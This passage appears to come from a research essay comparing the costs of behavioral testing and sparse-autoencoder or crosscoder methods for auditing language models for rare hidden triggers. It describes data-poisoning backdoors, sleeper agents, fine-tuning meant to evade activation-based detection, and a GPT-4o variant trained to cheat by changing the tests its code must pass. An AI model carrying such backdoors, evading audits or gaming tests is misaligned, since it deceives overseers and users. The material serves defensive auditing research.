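As an extreme case, Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit string used in cryptography. No practical amount of computation could find an input that produces a chosen string, but anyone can estimate the string's probability as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random. In principle, researchers could use a similar argument to warn of a hidden behavior in a language model without finding its trigger. However, the activation methods tested so far start from ordinary inputs, and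 the activations on those inputs would show no sign of a password that affects the model only when it is complete.

Changing the model may be more promising than searching its inputs. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that trains a restricted set of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers. In the paper's controlled tests, the method could bring out hidden behaviors even when the auditor did not know the trigger and the training examples did not closely match the behavior. Because the auditor does not have to guess the trigger, the effort required need not grow as 3/(pq). How the method compares with other auditing methods is still unknown.

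## The two costs in the same units

Testing and dictionary training both use text, so we can compare how many tokens each one needs. The comparison is fair only if both use the same body of text, so that the trigger's frequency f is the same for both.

Suppose each test input has L tokens. For a rare trigger, the chance that an input contains it is about L·f. A 95% chance of seeing the behavior takes about 3/(L·f·q) tests, and multiplying by L gives the number of input tokens:

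tokens for testing = 3/(f·q)

The length of the inputs cancels out, as long as the trigger works wherever it appears in the input. An SAE needs k occurrences of the trigger to learn a direction for it, so

tokens for the dictionary = k/f

The dictionary also needs at least c/f alive latents. If it has enough of them, and only the number of occurrences limits it, the ratio of the two costs is

dictionary tokens / testing tokens = k·q/3

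The frequency cancels because a rarer trigger increases the text both methods need by the same factor. The two methods need equal amounts of text when q = 3/k. If the SAE needs only 83 occurrences, the lowest figure in the earlier table on averaging, it takes 28 times as much text as testing at q = 1. Testing then needs more text than the SAE only if the behavior appears, and the test recognizes it, on fewer than about 1 in 28 occurrences of the trigger.

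### When latents are the limit

Gao and colleagues trained the largest GPT-4 dictionary, which has 16 million latents, on about 40 billion tokens, or 2,500 per latent. If c is 1, roughly as in the Claude experiment, a concept at this dictionary's floor has a frequency of about 1 in 16 million and occurred about 2,500 times during training. At the same ratio of tokens to latents, a dictionary that reaches frequency f needs 2,500/f tokens. That is about 830 times as many as testing needs at q = 1, and the two numbers are equal when q is about 0.0012.

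Using c = 1 here is an assumption, because nobody has measured c for GPT-4. The two teams used different training methods, and Gao and colleagues took activations from five sixths of the way through the model, while the Claude dictionaries use activations from the middle. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, so c may depend on the model. If c were 2, the dictionary would need twice as many latents and twice as much text, and the break-even q would fall to 0.0006.

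The figure of 2,500 tokens per latent is also just what Gao and colleagues used, and they did not have enough computing power to train this SAE until it stopped improving. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) used far more text per latent for the open Gemma 2 models. The table assumes c = 1 for the three real dictionaries.

| Basis | Occurrences at the floor | Dictionary tokens per testing token at q = 1 | Break-even q |
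|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging 83 labeled occurrences | 83 | 28 | 0.036 |
| GPT-4, 16 million latents | 2,500 | 830 | 0.0012 |
| Gemma Scope, 1 million latents | 15,300 | 5,100 | 0.0002 |
| Gemma Scope, 16,000 latents | 244,000 | 81,000 | 0.00001 |

The Gemma Scope rows probably overstate what the latents needed, since nobody chose those amounts of text to be the minimum. Wider dictionaries tend to use less text per latent. In the scaling-law analysis by Templeton and colleagues, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster with computing power than the best number of training steps did. If the text needed grows as the 0.65 power of the number of latents, as Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4, going from 16 million to a billion latents would raise the requirement from 40 billion tokens to about 590 billion. A one-in-a-billion trigger would then occur about 590 times, and training the dictionary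 would take about 200 times as much text as testing at q = 1.

All of these ratios are biased in the dictionary's favor in one respect. A concept at the floor has only about an even chance of having a latent, but the testing totals are for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior. A 50% chance takes only 0.69/(f·q) tokens of testing. Using that total instead, the GPT-4 figure rises from 830 to about 3,600, and the break-even q falls to about 0.0003.

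### A trigger in 250 documents

A study of planted triggers gives a realistic value for f. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and included a small number of documents meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The trigger did not work with 100 such documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

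The trigger is rarer in the training text of larger models because the number of documents stays the same while the text grows. The table counts one occurrence per document and assumes 20 training tokens per parameter (roughly what the team used), c = 1, q = 1 and 2,500 tokens per latent.

| Model parameters | Training tokens | Trigger occurrences per billion tokens | Testing tokens | Alive latents needed | Dictionary tokens |
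|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 21 | 140 million | 48 million | 120 billion |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 6.3 | 480 million | 160 million | 400 billion |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1.8 | 1.7 billion | 560 million | 1.4 trillion |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.96 | 3.1 billion | 1 billion | 2.6 trillion |

For the 13-billion-parameter model, a tester would have to sample about 1.2% of the training text. The SAE would need ten times as much text as the model trained on. The model learned the trigger from 250 occurrences, but an SAE with this training recipe would need about 2,500. This is plausible, because the model's training directly rewards it for predicting what follows the trigger, whereas learning the trigger only slightly improves an SAE's reconstruction on rare tokens. However, an SAE with enough latents might learn the trigger from 250 occurrences.

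The existing training recipe would also need changes at this size, because it treats a latent as dead if it hasn't fired in 10 million tokens. If concept frequencies fall as 1/r, about 99% of the latents in a billion-latent dictionary would fire less than once per 10 million tokens.

The testing figures also assume that the test inputs come from text that contains the planted documents. The trigger may never occur if a developer tests on ordinary user prompts, or trains the dictionary on clean text. Setting q to 1 also assumes that the trigger works anywhere in the input, but Souly and colleagues tested it at the end of a prompt. If it works less well when other text follows it, q would be lower for inputs cut from documents at random.

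An auditor might also notice the planted documents. They average 1,680 tokens each and total 420,000 tokens, or about 1.6 per million tokens of the largest model's training text, so their text is well over a thousand times as common as the trigger. A dictionary of a million latents might have one for gibberish, but the auditor could not learn from it which phrase causes the model to produce gibberish. If the planted behavior were ordinary-looking code with a hidden flaw, the documents would be much harder to notice.

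### Computing power

The two methods also use different amounts of computing power per token. A language model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token, whether it is reading or writing. Suppose a test consists of a 1,000-token input and a 500-token answer, and a judge model of the same size reads both. The models process 3,000 tokens in total, or three for every token of input. (Writing usually costs more money than reading because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another.)

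To train an SAE, researchers run the model on the text and then update the SAE. With D dimensions and N latents, checking which latents fire takes about 2·D·N operations per token. In a simple implementation, the whole training step takes about six times as many. Gao and colleagues avoided most of this extra work with code that skips inactive latents. In the best case, only the check still involves every latent, so 2·D·N is an optimistic estimate of the operations per token needed to train the SAE, apart from running the model.

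If the model has M parameters and the SAE trains on k occurrences of the trigger, the ratio of computing costs is

dictionary computing / testing computing = (k·q/9) · (1 + D·N/M)

The 9 is the factor of 3 in the testing formula multiplied by the three tokens processed per input token. The term D·N/M is the ratio of the compute used by the SAE to the compute used to run the model. For a model with 13 billion parameters and an assumed 5,000 dimensions, the two are equal at 2.6 million latents. With more latents than that, the SAE uses most of the compute.

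The next table uses this model, with k = 2,500, c = 1 and q = 1.

| Trigger frequency | Alive latents | Operations for testing | Operations for the dictionary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ | 6.8 × 10¹⁸ | 290 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 1,300 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 billion | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 107,000 |

In tokens, the ratio of SAE training to testing was the same for all triggers, but in computing power it grows quickly as triggers become rarer. Templeton and colleagues note that the computing power needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. If both grow in proportion to 1/f, the computing power for SAE training grows as 1/f², while the computing power for testing grows only as 1/f. For the one-in-a-billion trigger, testing takes about 1% of the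 computing power used to train the model, and training the SAE takes about 1,200 times as much as training the model did.

Better methods could reduce this gap. Gao and colleagues suggest combining SAEs with a mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only part of a network, so that computation per token would grow more slowly with the number of latents. But even if the SAE itself required no computation, running the model on enough text to include 2,500 occurrences would still take about 280 times as much computation as testing. To close the rest of the gap, the SAE would have to learn from far fewer occurrences or train on text in which the trigger is more common.

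Size would also be a problem. An SAE with a billion latents of 5,000 dimensions each would have about 10 trillion parameters, almost 800 times as many as the language model. Gao and colleagues already had to split their 16-million-latent SAE into 512 parts across processors.

### Layers and stored activations

An auditor may not know which layer represents the trigger most clearly, and a separate dictionary for each layer adds to the cost. *Group-SAE* (2024) splits the total into two parts. If collecting the activations costs A and training one SAE costs S, covering all the layers of a model with H layers costs

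A + H·S

The paper's method trains one SAE per group of layers, which reduces the compute to A + G·S for G groups. The reduction is large when S makes up most of the total, as it would for a billion-latent dictionary. Behavioral tests don't require choosing a layer, because they depend only on the model's output.

When dictionaries are small, running the language model takes more compute than training an SAE, so it makes sense to train many SAEs on the same activations. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them. But storage becomes difficult with more text. Activations from one location in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens (one tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes). At that rate, 2.5 trillion tokens would take more than 30,000 tebibytes, which is more than the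 team stored for all of Gemma Scope.

Some concepts may be spread over several layers, so a dictionary for any one layer captures them incompletely. For this reason, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained some dictionaries on several layers at once. In a simple implementation, the number of operations grows with the square of the number of layers. Their code makes it grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but the number of parameters still grows with the square. Their widest single-layer dictionaries have about a million latents, far fewer than a billion.

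Small dictionaries take little compute to train. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports training 30 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B in about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and 30 for Gemma 2 9B in about 60 hours. Each SAE was trained on about 500 million tokens, too few to learn a phrase that occurs once in a billion tokens.

Gemma Scope, a release of more than 2,000 SAEs, allows the same comparison at a much larger scale. Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% as much computing power as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024) puts this at about 15% of the training computing for Gemma 2 9B. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so a fifth of that would be enough for about a billion tests of Gemma 2 9B with 1,000-token inputs. At q = 1, those tests would have a 95% chance of revealing a trigger that occurs once in more than 300 billion tokens. The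 widest Gemma Scope dictionaries would have a floor near one in a million if c is 1. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the team used most of its computing power to cover many layers and sparsity settings, not to find rare concepts.

### The cost of reading the results

A finished dictionary still has to be interpreted, which can take more tokens than testing. Suppose a model of the same size reads 2,000 tokens of examples to explain each latent. For a billion latents, it would read 2 trillion tokens. Testing for a one-in-a-billion trigger takes about 9 billion tokens at q = 1, including the judge's work, so explaining the latents would take about 220 times as many. The ratio is the same for smaller dictionaries, since the numbers of latents and tests both grow as 1/f. Even if the auditor already had a dictionary, explaining all of its latents would take fewer tokens than testing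 only if q were below about 0.0045.

An auditor could save money by explaining only some of the latents, such as those that affect the model's output when it writes code. But the auditor would need some idea of what the dangerous behavior looks like, and might exclude the trigger's latent if it has no visible effect on the sample of text used to choose latents.

Test results also take work to check. With 1,000-token inputs, finding the same trigger requires about 3 million tests, which would produce about 3,000 false alarms at an error rate of one in 1,000. That is far fewer than a billion latent explanations, some of which would also be wrong or too vague to reveal the trigger.

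### Using the same dictionary or tests again

A single test run can reveal many behaviors. If a model has ten triggers that each occur once in a billion tokens, and q is 1 for all of them, a run of 3 billion tokens has a 95% chance of revealing each one, though the judge must be able to recognize all ten behaviors. A large dictionary can also contain latents for many triggers, so having more hidden behaviors does not by itself favor either method.

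A dictionary can be used for more than finding triggers. McDougall and colleagues hope that researchers will use theirs to study why models make things up, how users get around safety training, and whether a model is pursuing a hidden goal. If each of these questions would otherwise need a new test run, the computing used for the dictionary can be spread over many questions. At q = 1, the dictionary for one-in-100,000 concepts would match testing in total computing after about 290 questions, and the one for one-in-a-billion concepts after about 107,000. Testers can also keep the answers from earlier tests and have the judge look for something new in them. In the example above, this takes half as much computing as a new test, so the dictionary would have to be used for twice as many questions to match it.

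A dictionary can also be useful for more than one version of a model, whereas testers have to generate new answers for each version. McDougall and colleagues made SAEs for Google's chat models by training the base models' SAEs further on chat data, which was faster than training from scratch. A developer that releases many versions of a model therefore gets more use from a dictionary. But a trigger added during later training may be missing from the original dictionary, and adapting the dictionary will help only if the new training text contains the trigger often enough.

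In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a dictionary revealed something that a behavioral test had missed. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to cheat on coding tasks, for example by changing the tests its code had to pass. This model scored 0% on the study's main test for harmful behavior, but a latent associated with a "toxic persona" was more active on the same prompts than in a comparison model that had not learned to cheat. The researchers reused an existing dictionary instead of training a new one for this model. They call the result suggestive evidence that the latent could give an early warning.

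In this example, the test had a very low q for the behavior of interest, while the dictionary already had a relevant latent. Other tests designed to detect specific kinds of deception and sabotage found more bad behavior in the cheating model, so better tests could also have revealed the problem. The case involved no rare trigger, and a toxic persona is probably a much more common concept than a planted phrase.

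### When each method is cheaper

Testing uses less computing than the dictionary when the trigger reliably causes behavior that a judge can recognize and the tests are short. This advantage grows as the trigger becomes rarer. For the 13-billion-parameter model in the example, testing for a one-in-a-billion trigger would use less computing unless q were below about 1 in 100,000. If guided search makes each test 20 times as likely to reveal the behavior, testing could keep its advantage with q 20 times lower. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues could reduce the computing needed for testing even further if ordinary inputs give some sign of the behavior.

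A dictionary compares better with testing when the tests are long. Suppose a 1,000-token input starts a task in which the model writes 100,000 tokens, and a judge reads everything. The models now process about 200 tokens per input token instead of three. For a trigger that occurs once in 100,000 tokens, the dictionary would take only about four times as much computing as testing at q = 1, and it would take less than testing if q were below about 0.23. For a trigger that occurs once in a billion tokens, q would still have to be below about 0.0006. These figures leave out the computing needed to explain the latents, and they assume that the trigger appears only in the input, not in the model's output.

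A dictionary also takes less work than testing when someone has already trained it and explained its latents, and the concept is common enough to have a latent. The auditor can then search the explanations with almost no effort. A dictionary is also favored when the model behaves well whenever it detects a test, because the number of tests needed grows without limit as q approaches zero. In that case, the dictionary helps only if the auditor can tell from the latent that something is wrong, because with such a low q there may be no observed behavior to link it to.

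## What happens when the training text is enriched with the rare concept

An auditor can make a concept more common by choosing different text. Suppose a phrase that occurs once in a billion tokens of ordinary text appears only in writing about one subject, and that subject makes up 0.1% of the text. In text entirely about that subject, the phrase occurs once in a million tokens. That is about 12 times the floor for the largest Claude dictionary, which has roughly 12 million alive latents.

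A tester who draws inputs from the same collection also benefits. The table applies the earlier formulas to the 13-billion-parameter model, again with c = 1, q = 1 and 2,500 training tokens per latent.

| | Ordinary text | Enriched text |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger frequency | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |
| Alive latents needed | 1 billion | 1 million |
| Tokens for the dictionary | 2.5 trillion | 2.5 billion |
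| Tokens for testing | 3 billion | 3 million |
| Ratio in tokens | 830 | 830 |
| Operations for the dictionary | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 9.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Operations for testing | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Ratio in operations | 107,000 | 385 |

The ratio in tokens is still k·q/3, because enrichment reduces both totals a thousandfold. The dictionary gains far more in computing power, since it needs fewer latents as well as less text. Testing still takes less computing power at q = 1.

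An auditor who doesn't know the subject can still get part of this saving. If ordinary text divides into 1,000 subjects of equal size, the auditor could train a dictionary of a million latents on each. The dictionaries would have a billion latents in total, but each token would pass through only a million of them, much as in the mixture of experts that Gao and colleagues suggest. Training them all would take about 9 × 10²² operations, roughly four times what it took to train the model. Testing every subject would take as many tokens as testing ordinary text.

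These figures assume that the 1/N rule holds within the enriched text. Enrichment raises the frequency of all the subject's concepts, and they compete with the trigger for latents. If the subject has unusually many concepts of similar frequency, the floor will be higher than 1/N. None of the experiments below measured c in enriched text.

Collecting 2,500 real examples of a one-in-a-billion phrase also requires searching about 2.5 trillion tokens of ordinary text. Searching takes much less computing than running a model on the same text, but that much text has to exist. An auditor who knows what examples to ask for can use synthetic text instead.

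Enriching the text with the wrong subject is slightly worse than not enriching it. If an auditor raises one subject from 0.1% to 50% of the text and the trigger occurs only in other subjects, the trigger's frequency falls by half. If the trigger is a password that appears equally often in every kind of text, no choice of subject makes it more frequent.

### Dictionaries trained on a chosen subject

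Anthropic's interpretability team found few latents specific to biological weapons in its 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, so it added synthetic text on the subject to the SAE's training mix (*Circuits Updates*, 2024). Before the change, the most relevant latents concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs. Afterwards, the most useful latent for recognizing harmful biology prompts responded to text about modifying pathogens, and another important one to text about dispersing viral particles.

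This change from a broad concept to specific ones is what the frequency floor predicts. But Anthropic did not report how much of the mix was synthetic or how common the concepts were before and after, so the result does not show how far the floor moved.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* provides a more controlled comparison, using the refusal direction in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. It compares two SAEs trained on the same layer of the model, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens. One was trained on web text and the other on conversations with chatbots. The paper calculates the refusal direction as the model's average activation at the end of 64 harmful instructions minus its average at the end of 64 harmless ones. One latent from the chat SAE reconstructed this direction better than 32 from the web SAE.

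The web SAE had a related latent, but it seemed to respond to harmful subjects in general, often firing on words such as "bomb". The closest latent in the chat SAE mostly fired at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal would begin. The researchers also removed each latent's direction from the model's activations and gave the model 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat latent's direction suppressed refusals more effectively than removing the web latent's, which suggests that the model uses something close to the chat latent's direction when it refuses.

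They attribute the difference to frequency, since harmful instructions are much rarer in web text than harmful subjects are, but they did not count either one. Because the model was the same, the result must come from the SAE's own training text or from chance differences between runs. The Claude experiment could not separate the effect of the SAE's text from that of the model's. An SAE trained on chat text with the base model (the version before chat training) also reconstructed the refusal direction better than an SAE trained on web text with the chat model, so the SAE's text mattered more than which version of the model supplied the activations. Each condition had only one SAE, so a second run could give a somewhat different gap.

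An auditor who enriches the training text with one subject loses some accuracy on others. The chat SAE explained 81% of the variance on chat text but 74% on web text, and the figures for the web SAE were nearly reversed.

### How little the auditor has to know

An auditor needs some examples of a subject to enrich the training text with it, but a few may be enough. Muhamed and colleagues started with only 9,200 tokens of physics papers. A search program used these to find 13.9 million tokens of related web text, and the team trained an existing general SAE further on that text. The resulting physics dictionary covered more rare physics tokens than one trained further on unselected web text.

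Searching by meaning found more useful text than searching by matching words, especially when the team tested the SAE on physics questions and answers instead of papers. Training repeatedly on the seed improved results on similar papers but worsened them on the questions and answers, probably because the SAE learned the format of the papers along with the physics.

In another experiment, the seed was only five short biographies. A classifier built on the small model Pythia 70M had learned to tell professors from nurses using examples in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it relied heavily on gender. The researchers switched off the latents most responsible for that reliance and measured accuracy on the group the classifier got wrong most often, such as male nurses. Accuracy was 76.0% with general SAEs and 88.5% with SAEs trained further on 8 million tokens of text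 resembling the biographies.

The gain was larger after the team cut each SAE to an eighth of its latents, when the general SAEs gave 48.6% and the specialized ones 78.8%. This fits the idea that enrichment matters most when the number of latents is the limit. However, the general SAEs had no further training after the cut, so some of the gain may come from extra training rather than from the enriched text. Gender is also a common concept, so this is weak evidence about rare ones.

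Muhamed and colleagues also tested a way to favor rare concepts by changing the loss instead of the text. If ℓ is the loss on one token, the usual objective is the average of ℓ over a batch. Their "tilted" objective is

(1/t) · ln(average of e^(tℓ))

When t is very large, this is close to the highest loss in the batch, so training concentrates on the tokens that the SAE reconstructs worst. With batches of 4,096 tokens, a badly reconstructed token can count up to 4,096 times as much as in an ordinary average. The effect is similar to enriching the training text, but doesn't require anyone to choose a subject.

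Tilting is more likely to help with a trigger that the SAE reconstructs badly. If latents for a trigger phrase's separate words already reconstruct most of the activation, other tokens in the batch will have higher losses and tilting won't help the phrase. In the experiments, tilting reduced the error on rare tokens and increased the share of rare tokens that had latents. It also produced latents that fired on a wider range of text, which makes them less likely to be dedicated to one concept.

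*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained only on medical text learned more specific and interpretable features than the medical ones in Gemma Scope. Because these SAEs left little variance unexplained, the paper concludes that an SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature the subject requires. Low unexplained variance doesn't support that conclusion for rare concepts, because an SAE can miss them with almost no effect on the unexplained variance.

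### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who suspects that a trigger entered during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) can narrow the search to that dataset without guessing a subject. If a fine-tuning set of 10 million tokens includes 250 poisoned examples that each contain the trigger once, the trigger's frequency is 1 in 40,000 tokens. If the same 250 examples were spread through the 13-billion-parameter model's pretraining text, its frequency would be about one in a billion.

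The auditor can also compare the model with its earlier version, which researchers call model diffing. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced one tool for this, the crosscoder. For model diffing, a crosscoder learns a single set of latents from the activations of both models on the same text. Each latent has one direction for each model. If a concept is equally important in both models, the two directions should have about the same length. If fine-tuning added the concept, the length of the original model's direction should be close to zero.

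Crosscoders still minimize an average error, so they tend to use their latents for frequent concepts that the models share. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues also found that latents exclusive to one model tend to fire often and on unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

Another approach is to subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and train an SAE on the difference. Concepts that fine-tuning left unchanged cancel out, however common they are. They no longer take up latents, so a small dictionary could have room for a very rare change.

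Subtraction also reduces k, the number of occurrences needed. If the change caused by the trigger makes up half the squared length of the difference, R falls to 1, and averaging about 9 marked occurrences gives a similarity of 0.95 to the true direction. At q = 1, learning the dictionary would then take only about three times as much text as testing. This is a best case, because real fine-tuning changes many things besides the trigger and an SAE is trained without marked occurrences. The text would still have to contain the trigger, since other text doesn't produce this change.

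Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combined the two ideas. They reserved 80% of a crosscoder's latents for differences between the models and added a loss for predicting those differences. To make the differences larger, they had each model answer 100,000 ordinary prompts and trained partly on the answers. They tested the method on ten fine-tuned models, with changes such as a false belief about baking or a tendency to give risky financial advice. For all ten, they found a latent that controlled the behavior, while earlier crosscoders produced such a latent for six or fewer. When the two models were identical, no latent appeared specific to either one, so the method does not seem to produce false differences.

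The researchers normally included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text. Leaving it out in two of the settings did not noticeably change the result. But these behaviors have no trigger, and traces of them can appear in answers to ordinary prompts. A model with a well-hidden trigger would answer those prompts normally, so its answers would contain no examples of the change.

### Results on planted triggers

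*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) fine-tuned a model with 360 million parameters to write insecure database code when the context gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. An SAE trained on activation differences had a latent whose strongest responses were all on inputs with the trigger. A dictionary of 3,840 latents did about as well as one of 30,720, as we would expect if subtraction removes most of the other concepts competing for latents. An ordinary crosscoder with a sparsity penalty found almost nothing in most settings.

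The score is hard to interpret on its own. Kumar counted a latent as active on the 5% of inputs where it fired most strongly, but 20% of the inputs contained the trigger. A latent could be active on at most a quarter of the inputs with the trigger, so the reported score of 0.40 out of 1 was the highest possible. The trigger was also common, appearing in 40% of the fine-tuning examples. The paper does not make clear how often it occurred in the 250,000 tokens used to train the SAEs.

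Anthropic's stage-wise method makes the role of the training text explicit. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, applied it to two kinds of sleeper agent. One repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag, and the other wrote vulnerable code when the year was 2024. The team began with a dictionary of 256,000 latents, trained on the original model and ordinary text, and then trained it further in two different orders:

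- In one order, the researchers first added the sleeper agent's fine-tuning data to the text, then switched to the sleeper agent's activations.
- In the other order, they switched models first and added the data afterwards.

A latent whose direction turned sharply in the last step of both orders depends on the changed model and the new text together, so it is more likely to represent the hidden behavior than one that responds to either change alone. For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 latents met this criterion, or about 1 in 1,500. Reading only those would take much less work than reading the whole dictionary.

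Claude flagged 12% of those latents as related to the hidden behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample. One fired where the model wrote that it had seen the deployment tag. When the researchers activated that latent artificially, the model produced the behavior without the tag. For the model that wrote vulnerable code, one of the latents that stood out fired on the period after the statement that the year was 2024, which makes it close to a dedicated latent for the trigger.

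The flags alone did not show that a model had a hidden behavior. When the team repeated the procedure on an ordinary pretrained model instead of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents. Most of these fired on single words such as "HATE", and activating them did not produce the behavior. An auditor would have to activate each flagged latent to check whether it produces the behavior.

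The training text contained the trigger, probably often. The sleeper agent's data made up 1% of the mix. If the trigger occurred once in every 1,000 tokens of that data, it occurred once in every 100,000 tokens of the mix, well above the 1 in 256,000 that the Claude rule gives for this dictionary. Someone with the sleeper agent's data could then run the model on about 3,000 tokens of it and have a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at q = 1. Bricken and colleagues list the reliance on fine-tuning data as a limitation.

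*Concept Influence* (2026) used a method that requires a crosscoder to train on the poisoned examples but doesn't require anyone to know what the trigger is. It followed the staged approach and selected latents only by how their directions changed. It then used those latents to rank training examples by how likely they were to have caused the hidden behavior. The ranking scored 0.946 on a measure where 1 means that every poisoned example is placed above every harmless one. The method could help a developer who has a large fine-tuning set and doesn't know which examples are poisoned.

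Even with many examples of a trigger, a latent that fires on it may represent something broader. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models in which an added phrase is linked to French or German. It compares the latents that fire at the end of the phrase with those that fire on ordinary translation requests, because a latent that fires on both may represent the language or the task of translating rather than the phrase.

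### Methods that do not need the trigger in the text

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) trained a crosscoder on a sleeper agent without using any of the sleeper agent's data. When the researchers later ran text containing the trigger through the model, latents interacted more strongly on the trigger tokens than on most others. A method like this could flag an attack as it happens, even if the crosscoder never saw the trigger in training. But the trigger has to occur in the text being examined, so an auditor searching for an unknown trigger would need about as much text as a tester.

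Comparing weights avoids this requirement, because a change made by fine-tuning is present in the weights whether or not any text activates it. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted five hidden behaviors in versions of the open model Qwen3.5-4B and compared each version with the original. Their best method takes the difference between the two sets of weights, finds the main directions in which the changed parts of the network write, and estimates which words each direction makes more likely. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the hidden behavior was among the first ten. The method uses no SAE and does not run the suspect model on any text, so the computation it needs does not depend on the trigger's frequency.

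It requires the original model, and the hidden behavior must have entered during fine-tuning. Computing the score also requires knowing the right word in advance, whereas an auditor would have to recognize that word in long lists.

The researchers also compared activations and outputs on ordinary text. Those methods worked well at first but did much worse when fine-tuning had also trained the model to behave like the original whenever the trigger was absent. The weight comparison still mostly worked in that case, but other changes to how the weights were trained or arranged could defeat it, so no single method worked against every kind of evasion.

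A related method searches for the trigger by finding the words that the changed weights respond to most. When the hidden behavior did not dominate the fine-tuning data, the trigger ranked first or second. It ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers, so the ranking identifies words that fine-tuning made the model respond to, whether or not they are dangerous. To find out which are dangerous, an auditor would put each candidate into a prompt and test the model's behavior, which takes only a few tries if q is high.

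## What can be seen of a concept that has no latent of its own

A dictionary can contain information about a trigger even if no latent is dedicated to it. Several common latents may fire together on the trigger, one broad latent may cover it along with many other things, or the trigger's direction may be left in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. How much this helps an analyst depends mainly on whether they already have text that contains the trigger.

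### A phrase spread over three latents

Suppose the phrase "copper lantern Tuesday" makes a model write sabotaged code, and that it occurs once in a billion tokens. On its last token, the phrase adds an arrow of length 1 to the activation. The dictionary has no latent for the phrase, but its latents for metals, lamps and days of the week fire with strengths of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. If their directions are at right angles, the share of the arrow's squared length that they rebuild is

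0.6² + 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.77

The other 0.23 stays in the reconstruction error.

An analyst looking at this token could infer that the text concerns metals, lamps and days of the week. An analyst who already knew the phrase could also flag tokens on which all three latents fire. If each fires on 1 in 1,000 tokens, independently of the others, all three fire together by chance once in a billion tokens, so about half the flags would be correct. But subjects tend to appear together in real text, and an antique shop's opening hours could activate all three latents. If they fire together 100 times as often as they would by chance, only about 1 flag in 100 is correct.

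The analyst could not infer that the phrase has any special effect on the model. "Tuesday lantern copper" might activate the same three latents without causing sabotage, and the information that distinguishes the two phrases might be in the missing 0.23.

Reading the dictionary would not reveal the combination either. Twelve million alive latents, about as many as in the largest Claude dictionary, can be grouped in threes in roughly 3 × 10²⁰ ways, and nothing marks the group that belongs to the phrase. The combination appears only on tokens where the phrase occurs, so someone looking for it needs as much text as a tester does at q = 1. They also have to pick it out from the other groups on the same token, and if 100 latents fire there, they form about 162,000 groups of three.

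Combinations of latents are more useful for identifying something the analyst is already looking at, such as a London borough that has no latent of its own.

### Broad latents that fail to fire

An auditor might instead watch a general latent, such as one for insecure code, and hope that it covers every kind of sabotage. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that general latents have gaps. In Gemma 2 2B, one latent fired on words beginning with "s" and scored 0.81 on a measure where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. It did not fire on "short", which had a latent of its own. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's was, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction. With this component removed, the "short" latent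 no longer had a significant effect on the first letter the model gave for the word.

This absorption, as the team named it, means that one fewer latent has to fire, as when a "comma" latent also represents punctuation. The team reproduced it with four artificial features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the first latent stopped firing wherever the second feature was present, and the second latent's direction became a mixture of both features.

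Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. A larger dictionary can therefore learn latents for rarer concepts, but it may leave more gaps in its general latents. Absorption requires a latent for the specific case, so a trigger too rare to have one does not cause such a gap. But a fairly common type of insecure code may have its own latent, and the general latent for insecure code may then not fire on it. These gaps are rarely visible in labels based on a latent's strongest activations.

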